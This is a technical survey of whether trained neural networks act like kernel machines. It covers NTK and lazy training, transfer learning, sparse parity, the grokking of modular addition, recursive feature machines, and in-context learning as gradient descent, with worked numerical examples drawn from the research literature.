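In *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, interstice uses Yang and Hu's work to argue that fixed kernels fail to capture feature learning, which is central to neural networks. A trained image network may contain a unit that detects cars. In the lazy regime, hidden units keep the functions they started with, so any car detector would have to exist by chance before training. A big enough random network would contain a few, but they would be so rare that they would barely affect the kernel.

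Transfer learning, where developers train a network on one task and adapt it to another with less data, is a problem for the same reason. With a fixed kernel, training on the old task only changes the starting function for the new task. Suppose the new task has one training example, a test input has similarity 0.5 to it, and the old task left the output at 1 on both. If the new example's label is also 1, training changes nothing and the network predicts 1 for the test input. If the new task uses the same feature with the opposite sign, the label is −1. Fitting it lowers the output on the training example by 2 and the test prediction by 1, to 0. A network that had not been trained on the old task and started from zero would have predicted −0.5, which has the right sign. So the old task helps only if its features relate to the output in the same way in the new task, and otherwise it can do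 harm.

Yang and Hu prove a stronger result for the common kind of transfer that discards the old output layer. In the kernel limit, pretraining gives no advantage over a random start, even if the whole network is retrained on the new task. They tested this with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. The kernel's lists were essentially random. Feature-learning networks separated US cities from states, more clearly as the networks got wider. On analogy questions, such as which word relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman", the infinitely wide feature-learning network outperformed both the kernel and finite-width networks.

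In the comments on interstice's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the informal argument covered only one step of gradient descent. After interstice replied that Jacot and colleagues had proved the result for any number of steps, Wentworth accepted the mathematics but doubted the interpretation. Researchers who study the insides of networks often find features in combinations of units, where many tiny changes could add up to a large one. He also took the experiments to show that kernels capture nearly everything important about networks' performance on their original task. If kernels couldn't transfer to new tasks, transfer in ordinary networks would need a completely different explanation from their good performance, which he found implausible.

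Interstice conceded that a combination of units weighted by their effect on the output does change, because the output changes. Almost all other combinations don't, and neither does the tangent kernel, which determines what the network learns next. Interstice also withdrew the claim that a fixed kernel can't transfer at all, and argued instead that it transfers as little as possible.

Wentworth had found one study of transfer with tangent kernels, but interstice reported that its kernel was computed from a network already trained in the ordinary way, so the kernel was a learned one. Another study compared ordinary training with the exact solution for the network's initial kernel. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on small photographs and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Wentworth said this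 moved him "moderately" towards interstice's view.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, later made a case much like Wentworth's. They propose defining features by the whole hidden layer, and they prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden values changes during training however wide the network is. In an experiment on text with a ReLU network of width 10,000, the largest change in any single unit of the last hidden layer was about 0.10, while the layer as a whole moved a distance of 4.9. At width 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6.

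The proof doesn't show that lazy training improves transfer, because it concerns a sum over all the units. That sum is proportional to n, and Yang and Hu's estimates imply that lazy training changes it by at most about √n. In a wide enough network the relative change is negligible, so a new output layer would rely on nearly the same similarities as before training. The experiment isn't a clean test of the lazy limit either. The distance moved by the whole layer doubled from the smaller width to the larger, whereas it would have stayed about the same if each unit's change shrank like 1/√n. The typical change per unit rose from about 0.05 to 0.06, so these networks were not approaching the lazy limit as width increased.

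### The gap in image classifiers

The most detailed measurements of how kernels change come from image classifiers and are several years old. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet20 network on small photographs for 200 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at various points and finished training with that. The final error measures how useful the kernel had become by the time of the switch.

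When Fort and colleagues switched from the ordinary network to its straight-line approximation after three or four epochs, the error was at most a third of the initial kernel's. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, the error was about the same as the fully trained network's. The kernel changed very quickly during the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slow, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant. Even when they continued training the ordinary network at a very low learning rate, it still beat the approximation if the switch came in the first few epochs, but this advantage disappeared for later switches.

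This evidence counts against premise 1 if the kernel is fixed, but supports it fairly well if the kernel is learned. A kernel machine describes most of training well in these networks, provided the learning rate is low and the kernel comes from a network that has already learned from the data.

The gap also grows with the amount of data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks and kernels to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. They used the NTK scaling and learning rates at which the kernels could also converge, so that the networks and kernels would become identical at infinite width. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the initial kernel of the finite network.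 If these trends continue, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the initial kernel.

Changing the width of the network from 64 to 16 or 1,024 lowered its exponent only to about 0.28. With 4,000 training images, increasing the width first reduced the network's error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Vyas and colleagues note that the kernel theory applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while in practice it is usually much smaller. They also took kernels from networks already trained on a fixed number of images, and these kernels still improved more slowly with additional data than the networks did. They dispute that the kernel mostly settles early, because in their experiments it kept improving at a uniform rate through most of training.

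St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which kernels often beat fully connected networks of finite width but usually lost to convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that a wide convolutional network and its kernel improved at a similar rate on small photographs up to about 10,000 training examples. A test with little data or an easy task can therefore make a network look more like a fixed kernel machine than it would in ordinary use.

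### Language models and other recent measurements

The tangent kernel of a language model is hard to compute. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that the gradients for 1,000 inputs to a model with 100 million parameters and 100 possible outputs would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoids storing them by approximating only the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

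Lin applied this method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using passages from a collection of simple stories. The kernel's strongest patterns matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of patterns from a standard analysis of the model's activations. This is evidence that the trained kernel reflects grammar, but it doesn't measure how far training moved the kernel. Lin also tracked the kernel during training in a much smaller network that learned modular addition. Some of the kernel's strongest patterns matched useful features before training, while others did so only as the network learned.

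*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports that training substantially reorganized the distances between materials in a network's neural tangent kernel. Before training, those distances largely followed differences in composition. Fewer than ten directions dominated the trained kernel.

A few strong directions can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the expected gap between training and test error using the gradients at the end of training, where earlier theory used those at initialization. In the simplest case, a direction with eigenvalue μ adds

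(μ / (μ + λ))²

to an effective dimension, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With λ = 1, a direction with eigenvalue 100 adds 0.98 and one with eigenvalue 0.01 adds only 0.0001. The bound is proportional to the square root of the effective dimension divided by the number of examples, so it improves if training concentrates the kernel in a few directions. However, Kharel and colleagues define test error as error on fresh noisy answers to the same inputs, so their bound doesn't apply out-of-distribution.

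The best evidence that language models behave like kernel machines comes from fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a specific task. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language tasks with little training data. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's original training, fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel machine that used the model's tangent kernel from before fine-tuning. This is lazy training, but it starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. It probably doesn't build new procedures, though it can use any that the original training left in the kernel.

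### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is a simple task where learning the right features matters a lot. Each input is a list of n random bits, and the label records whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1. The learner has to find those k bits. With n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 candidate rules. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples identify the right rule more than 99% of the time.

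A fixed kernel needs far more data. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, the parity of three bits is their product (up to an overall sign), and the 4,060 three-bit products are uncorrelated with one another. A kernel that treats all bits alike, such as the Gaussian kernel or the NTK of a wide fully connected network, must give each of these products the same weight. If every input has similarity 1 to itself, the weights of all products, of any number of bits, add up to 1, so each three-bit product has a weight of at most 1/4,060.

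A kernel machine also needs a minimum amount of data. With m training examples, it can produce only combinations of the m functions K(x, x₁), ..., K(x, xₘ). Because the 4,060 products are uncorrelated, these functions can account for at most a fraction m/4,060 of the variation in the labels, averaged over the possible rules. With 400 examples this is less than 10%, and accounting for half takes at least 2,030 examples. With k = 5 there are 142,506 rules, so the minimum for half rises to 71,253, although 25 examples would still be enough to identify the rule. The limit applies to every fixed kernel. A kernel that gives more weight to the right three bits would do well on that rule, but it would have to do worse on others.

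Training could overcome this limit by changing the kernel, as it did in the example with two coordinates. If the hidden layer's output stopped depending on the 27 irrelevant bits, only eight distinct inputs would remain, and a small number of examples would cover them.

Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of ordinary network learn sparse parities. The number of training steps they need grows like a power of n that increases with k, much as the number of candidate rules does. The error stays close to chance for most of training and then drops suddenly. The paper also showed that the networks make steady progress before the drop, rather than searching blindly until they find the answer by luck. The average gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits, and training gradually amplifies that difference before the error visibly changes.

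Staircase functions are easier for networks to learn because networks can find the relevant bits one at a time. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term after the first multiplies the previous term by one new bit. Göring and colleagues found that networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than their kernels on these functions once they had about 1,000 training examples.

### Learned features without a learned procedure

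A network that has found the three relevant bits still has to compute their parity. It could use a learned procedure made of small steps, combining two of the bits and then combining the result with the third. It could also store the answers to the eight possible cases. Both versions would have learned the same features and make the same predictions, so we couldn't tell them apart by their accuracy or by the change in which bits they rely on. With 20 relevant bits, a table would need about a million entries, so a small network that got every case right would be much more likely to be using a procedure.

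How much a kernel changes is an even weaker clue. Göring and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, which leave no rule to learn. For convolutional networks on small photographs, the distance between the initial and final kernels didn't distinguish the two groups. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly affected the test error.

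They had a similar problem with a measure of how much of a hidden layer the network uses for each feature. With 20,000 examples and shuffled labels, the last layer showed the pattern they associate with feature learning, while correct labels gave a more diffuse pattern. Yet the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with correct ones.

So a network can change its features a great deal just to memorize. Large changes in the kernel count against the version of the reply that relies on fixed kernels, but they don't show that the network learned a procedure. To find out whether it did, researchers have to work out what the changed hidden units compute.

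## Modular addition: from stored answers to a learned algorithm

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock, so 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail what the hidden units of a network trained on this task compute. Researchers have also studied kernel machines on the same task, both with a fixed kernel and with one that adapts to the data.

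### Stored answers come first

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. The training set was a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 pairs. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 3 comes after 2.

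Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other 8,939 pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking, a name Power and colleagues introduced in 2022.

Early in training, the network behaves like a predictor that works by similarity. Two inputs are similar only if they have the same number in the same position, which is misleading in modular addition. For example, every other pair that starts with 3 or ends with 4 has a different sum modulo 5 from (3, 4), so none of the most similar training examples has the right answer.

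We can check this with the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel from the section on wide networks. We train it on the other 24 pairs, with one output for each possible answer and a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. At (3, 4), the correct answer, 2, gets a score of −0.17 and each wrong answer gets 0.26, so the correct answer ranks last even though the training data covered 96% of the table.

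### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. This trigonometric algorithm has four steps:

1. For each input number a, the network looks up the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the values for a and b into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v and the matching formula for sines.
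3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds these scores over the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With modulus 5, frequency 1 and inputs 3 and 4, the angles are 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The cosine of the combined angle is

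(−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

and its sine comes to 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits on the circle. The scores are then:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The algorithm needs no separate rule for wrapping around, because a full turn leaves the angle where it was. With modulus 113, however, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the runner-up, which scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

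The best evidence that the network works this way comes from ablations, in which researchers delete or replace part of a network and measure the effect. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the hidden activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

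The network has learned a procedure, although its first step is a lookup table. That table holds ten values for each of the 113 numbers, or 1,130 in all, while a table of sums would need 12,769 entries. The network then applies the same multiplications to every pair. A short general method has replaced a long list of answers, as the compression argument predicts.

The network also contained the algorithm well before its test accuracy improved. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the training pairs without using the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training accuracy stayed perfect and test performance stayed poor, but deleting the frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, because the network was gradually coming to rely on the algorithm instead of stored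 answers. Test loss fell suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as training removed what was left of the memorized solution. For thousands of passes the network contained both the algorithm and stored answers, so a network with poor test accuracy may still have learned a procedure.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the task. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer used every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

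### Why a fixed kernel needs so much of the table

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that fixed kernels fail on this task whenever they treat the numbers interchangeably and see too few of the p² pairs, where p is the modulus. There is a constant C such that, with fewer than Cp² training pairs, any such kernel method has an expected squared error at least half that of a machine that always outputs zero. The share of the table that such a kernel method needs therefore doesn't shrink as the modulus grows.

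The proof uses symmetry. Training works the same way however the numbers are labelled, as it does for the unseen symbols in the template tasks, so learning the addition table is exactly as hard as learning a version with its rows, columns and answers shuffled. There are an enormous number of these shuffled tables, and a fixed kernel can't approximate most of them from a small share of the pairs, for the same reason that it can't learn sparse parities from a few examples.

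Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient descent on a network has the same symmetry. The limit does not apply to the network because the network can change its kernel in response to the data. Their definition of a kernel method excludes such changes. Otherwise any learned function would count as a kernel method, by the construction that ruled out premise 3 for kernel machines in general.

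The theorem concerns squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether accuracy must also be poor. The example with 24 pairs suggests why this is hard to settle. A kernel that treated pairs sharing a number as slightly less similar than pairs sharing none would rank the right answer first, even though all its scores would be close to zero.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove a much better result for networks with squaring units that learn features. If such a network fits its training data exactly, with a margin close to the largest possible for the size of its weights, it needs only about p^(5/3) pairs to generalize, ignoring constants and logarithms. As a share of the full table of p^2 pairs, this halves each time p grows eightfold.

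In these experiments, the neural tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically. This happened both in networks with one hidden layer and in a one-layer transformer. With much smaller initial weights, a network has to leave the lazy regime before it can fit the data. In the networks with one hidden layer, using these smaller weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training.

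### What causes the delay?

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose a general explanation in which a network first fits its training data using roughly its initial kernel, which gives a poor solution, and only later learns features that generalize. They expect generalization to be delayed when the initial kernel suits the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to learn the rule but not so much that fitting the data already requires it.

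In the main example, the answer depends on the square of the input's component along one hidden direction in D dimensions. The initial kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, and delayed generalization can occur when the number of examples is between these two. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small enough constant eliminated it. If this explanation is right, the kernel reply describes the start of training well but not the end.

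A competing explanation relies mainly on weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, and that weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs. This is close to the compression argument, with weight size in place of program length. It also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks took longer to generalize with less weight decay and never generalized without regularization.

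But Kumar and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it still generalized late, while the overall size of its weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization unclear. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through the many solutions that fit the training data exactly, towards one with learned features. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift.

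*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) disputes the lazy-to-rich explanation for transformers that learn modular addition. When Kumar and colleagues multiplied the output by α, they also divided the learning rate by α² to keep the training steps comparable. This works for plain gradient descent with squared error. But AdamW already rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the division makes the steps smaller. It also weakens weight decay, because common software multiplies the decay by the learning rate. With α = 10, both the step size and the weight decay fall by a factor of 100, which could delay generalization without any change in laziness.

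When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, a larger output scale made the network generalize sooner. They also found that its features changed throughout training, with no lazy phase at the start. These results don't necessarily contradict Mohamadi and colleagues, whose transformer used plain gradient descent and almost no regularization. The lazy-to-rich explanation may be right for that setup but not for the more usual one.

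*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which solution is preferred from that of when training reaches it. Near a given solution, the volume of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If one solution has λ = 10 and another λ = 20, making ε ten times smaller shrinks the first volume by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the second by 10²⁰.

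For a network with squaring units and modulus 113, Cullen and colleagues' formula adds 169 to λ for each distinct hidden unit in the generic case, up to a ceiling. A solution with fewer distinct units therefore occupies far more volume in parameter space. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with high λ to a generalizing one with low λ, and their estimates of λ from the training data tracked the onset of generalization. This would explain why training eventually favors the algorithm, but the length of the delay before generalization depends on the optimizer.

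### A kernel machine that finds the same structure

So far the results suggest a clean contrast: fixed kernels store answers and networks learn algorithms. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, complicate it with a kernel machine that learns modular arithmetic. They use a recursive feature machine, which compares inputs through a matrix M that it repeatedly re-estimates. One of their kernels is

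k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

Training starts with M equal to the identity matrix and repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine f exactly to the training data, using the current M.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the input at every training example, and average the products of these gradients: G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. If f has several outputs, add up their contributions.
3. Replace M with the square root of G.

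The matrix G is the average gradient outer product. It records which directions in the input affect the output most. If the fitted function were 3x₁, for example, its gradient would be (3, 0) everywhere. G would have a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, M would have a 3 there, and the next kernel would ignore x₂. (The neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the parameters instead.)

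The machine contains no neural network and never runs gradient descent. Its training error is zero in every round, because each round begins by solving for an exact fit. Yet with modulus 61, its test accuracy stayed close to zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Mallinar and colleagues found that M had been changing steadily throughout. The part of M that links the first number of one pair to the second number of another was developing the stripes of a circulant matrix, in which each row is a copy of the row above shifted by one place.

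To see why stripes help, write g(d) for the entry where the two positions differ by d. Take two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that don't have the same number in either position. Apart from a constant, which we can include in g, their similarity is

(g(a′ − b) + g(a − b′))²

The two differences are equal exactly when the pairs have the same sum. Modulo 5, (3, 4) and (1, 1) both sum to 2, and both differences are 2. The pairs (3, 4) and (1, 2) have different sums, and the differences are 2 and 1. If the values of g are random and average zero, the expected similarity is four times the average of g² when the differences are equal, and only about twice that average when they are unequal. So pairs with the same sum are, on average, about twice as similar as pairs with different sums, even if they have no number in common. Combining many training pairs then gives the right answer.

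Mallinar and colleagues confirmed that the stripes are what matters by building random stripes into an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine, which outperformed the machine that learned its stripes. Networks with one hidden layer develop the same stripes in their weights. The researchers transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix and trained such networks on 17.5% of the pairs. These networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes, while networks trained without the transformation hadn't reached it after 3,000.

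Stripes also connect the kernel machine to the trigonometric algorithm. A circulant matrix turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so a kernel with such a matrix implicitly represents the numbers as sines and cosines. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices computes the same function as a version of the trigonometric algorithm that uses all frequencies. The proof assumes a separate matrix for each answer and training on the whole table. They only conjecture that the same mechanism explains how their machine behaves when it uses a single matrix and trains on a fraction of the table.

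For multiplication, the stripes appear only when the numbers are listed as successive powers of one number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers repeat every four steps, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer reduces multiplication to addition in the same way. Earlier analyses looked for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers, and so suggested a less interpretable algorithm that used every frequency. A learned algorithm can therefore look disordered to researchers who don't know which mathematics to apply.

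### Kernel or algorithm?

The machine that Mallinar and colleagues built is strictly a kernel machine in every round, yet it gets new sums right because its measure of similarity has the structure of addition. So a model can be a kernel machine and also have learned an algorithm, and premise 3 fails here because training put the rule into the kernel. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues, because training uses the answers to set the machine's kernel.

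Unlike the transformer, the kernel machine still needs its training pairs after training. Its designers also supplied more of the solution. The machine learned the matrix M from the data, but the designers wrote the loop that updates M, and the square in the kernel supplies the multiplication.

Mallinar and colleagues think their result also counts against the lazy-to-rich explanation as a general account of grokking. Their machine has no lazy phase, since its features improve from the early rounds, and it has no network weights for weight decay to shrink. Most measures of feature learning also began to improve early in their neural networks. But delays in different kinds of model can have different causes, so this doesn't rule out a lazy phase in the networks that Mohamadi and colleagues studied.

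### A small and closed task

Modular addition is a weak test of generalization to unfamiliar inputs. The test pairs come from the same finite table as the training pairs, and with modulus 113 each number appears in each position in about 34 training pairs. The test set contains no new numbers, and the network has no input slot for one. A lookup table of the training pairs would still fail on the test pairs, because they combine familiar numbers in new ways. But success on these new combinations is much weaker evidence than is needed to use the compression argument to predict behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

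The training conditions matter as well. Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay and many thousands of passes through a small dataset. With more data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. They also stress that their analysis took much manual work on a single small task, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

The algorithm also involves little search. The network computes the position of the correct answer directly, without generating options or trying them out. The output layer does score all 113 possible answers and pick the highest, but any classifier does this with a list of answers its designer fixed in advance.

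## In-context learning: a learned procedure that may itself be a kernel method

Modular addition has a single table of answers for a network to learn, whereas in-context learning has a separate table for each input. The network receives a prompt containing a few solved examples and a new question, and answers the question without changing its parameters. Researchers can therefore test a trained network on a task it was not trained on by putting examples of that task in the prompt. In-context learning is the closest experimental counterpart to the inference network in Scientist AI, which takes a body of evidence as input.

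### Comparing prompts and comparing examples

The word "kernel" can refer to two different comparisons here. Suppose a prompt P contains the examples (x₁, y₁), ..., (xₙ, yₙ) and a query q. On the kernel view of trained networks, the whole prompt is one input, and the network compares it with the prompts P₁, P₂, ... that it saw in training:

f(P) = Σⱼ aⱼ K(P, Pⱼ)

A network could also compare the query with the examples inside the same prompt:

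f(P) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(q, xᵢ)

Premise 1 is about the first formula. The second formula describes a method for solving a new task, and the method works on examples that never appeared in training.

Simple measures of similarity between whole prompts help little even on easy tasks. Suppose each task has a hidden list of weights w, each answer is w · x plus a little noise, and all the inputs and weights come from a standard normal distribution. If we compare prompts number by number, two prompts with the same w are on average exactly as far apart as two prompts with different weights, because each prompt has new inputs and so the answers are uncorrelated too. To recognize that two prompts pose the same task, a network has to work out how the answers in each depend on the inputs.

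### Gradient descent inside a prompt

One way to solve such a task is to fit a linear model to the examples in the prompt. The least-squares loss is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, which equals −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ when w = 0. A step of size η from zero therefore gives w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

w₁ · q = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

A single attention layer can compute this sum, because attention adds up the contents of earlier positions, weighted by their scores. Ordinary attention applies the softmax function so that the scores are positive and add up to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax, so the score of example i can be xᵢ · q, and its content can be yᵢ. The layer then carries out the gradient step for every prompt with the same parameters.

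Suppose the examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with answer 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with answer −1. The query is (1, 1), and η = 1. The step gives w₁ = (2, −1), and the prediction is

2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1

This is also the output of a kernel machine whose training set is the prompt, with kernel x · x′ and weights 2 and −1. The machine predicts by similarity, yet it follows the linear rule however far the input is from the examples, returning 100 at (100, 100).

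One step of gradient descent isn't always enough. If the second example is (1, 1) with answer 1, the same w still fits, but one step with η = 1 predicts 4 at (1, 1) because the two inputs overlap and the sum counts the shared part twice. With η = 0.5, the first step gives 2, the second gives 1.25, and further steps bring the prediction to 1. Gradient descent run to the end gives the least-squares solution, and adding a penalty on large w gives ridge regression. Both are kernel machines over the prompt with the same kernel, x · x′, but their weights on the examples account for the overlap between inputs.

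*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a transformer with one layer of linear attention achieves its lowest possible loss on linear-regression data when its parameters implement a single step of gradient descent.

### What trained transformers compute

Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) tested whether training finds this solution. According to the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, they trained small transformers on regression prompts and compared them with actual gradient descent. A network with one layer of linear attention learned parameters that matched the construction. Its predictions also responded to small changes in the input in the same direction as those of one gradient step, with a cosine similarity of 1.

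The match was weaker for other networks. Transformers with several linear layers usually did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, using one extra parameter that the researchers tuned. With ordinary softmax attention, the similarity stayed below 1. The review *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* accepts the one-layer result but considers it almost inevitable once everything is linear, and suspects that the researchers tried variants until one fitted. That is a reasonable objection to the name "gradient descent", but it matters less for the kernel reply because the variant is also a general way of fitting whatever examples the prompt contains.

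Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied deeper networks with ordinary attention. They proved that a transformer can perform one gradient step with a fixed number of layers and a hidden size proportional to the number of dimensions. With a hidden size proportional to the square of that number, it can instead update an exact ridge regression with one new example. Each additional step requires more layers. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but leave open whether training finds them.

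They then trained a 16-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on noiseless problems in eight dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt. With fewer than eight examples, many linear rules fit perfectly, so methods that fit the data can still give different predictions for the next one. The network's predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares and much further from those of a single gradient step. Networks of other depths, or trained on noisier data, behaved like other standard methods. Akyürek and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that one can decode the fitted weights w from the late layers. This suggests that the network computes the rule before it produces its answer, although a network doesn't necessarily use everything that researchers can decode from it.

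In a similar experiment with 20 dimensions, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It argues that a network relying on memorized prompts or weights could not be this accurate on new linear functions. But these networks saw a new task in every training prompt, so their training rewarded a general method. Networks trained repeatedly on a limited set of tasks are a harder test, because they could do well in training by memorizing the set.

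### How many tasks training needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by drawing a fixed set of M weight vectors in eight dimensions and training a transformer only on prompts generated from them. Each prompt had 16 noisy examples. They varied M up to about a million while keeping the total amount of training fixed, at 128 million prompts in the main experiment.

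For a network trained this way, the best possible strategy is to compare the prompt with the stored tasks. It gives each stored weight vector wⱼ a share pⱼ proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wⱼ · xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and then predicts with the weighted average Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ. This is convex-hull interpolation between tasks. For tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, the best strategy is ridge regression, which needs no list of tasks.

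The two strategies give very different answers on a new task. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the stored weights are 1 and 3, and σ² = 0.25. The prompt contains one example, with input 1 and answer 5. The stored weight 3 fits this example much better than 1 and gets practically the whole share, so the stored-task strategy predicts 3 at input 1, while ridge regression predicts 4. If the prompt repeats the example 15 times, ridge regression predicts 4.92 and the stored-task strategy still predicts 3.

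With up to about 64 tasks, the network closely matched the stored-task strategy, so it was nearly perfect on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The turning point came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, extra training on the same tasks made the network rely more on the stored tasks, while above it, extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression, including on new tasks. This happened even though the network had already seen each task thousands of times. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on weight vectors halfway between two stored ones, where the stored-task strategy does badly.

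The networks trained on many tasks settled on ridge regression, although the stored-task strategy would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues tested whether these networks had stored the tasks but could not keep them all precisely. They blurred each task in the stored-task strategy and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The networks still did better than the blurred strategy.

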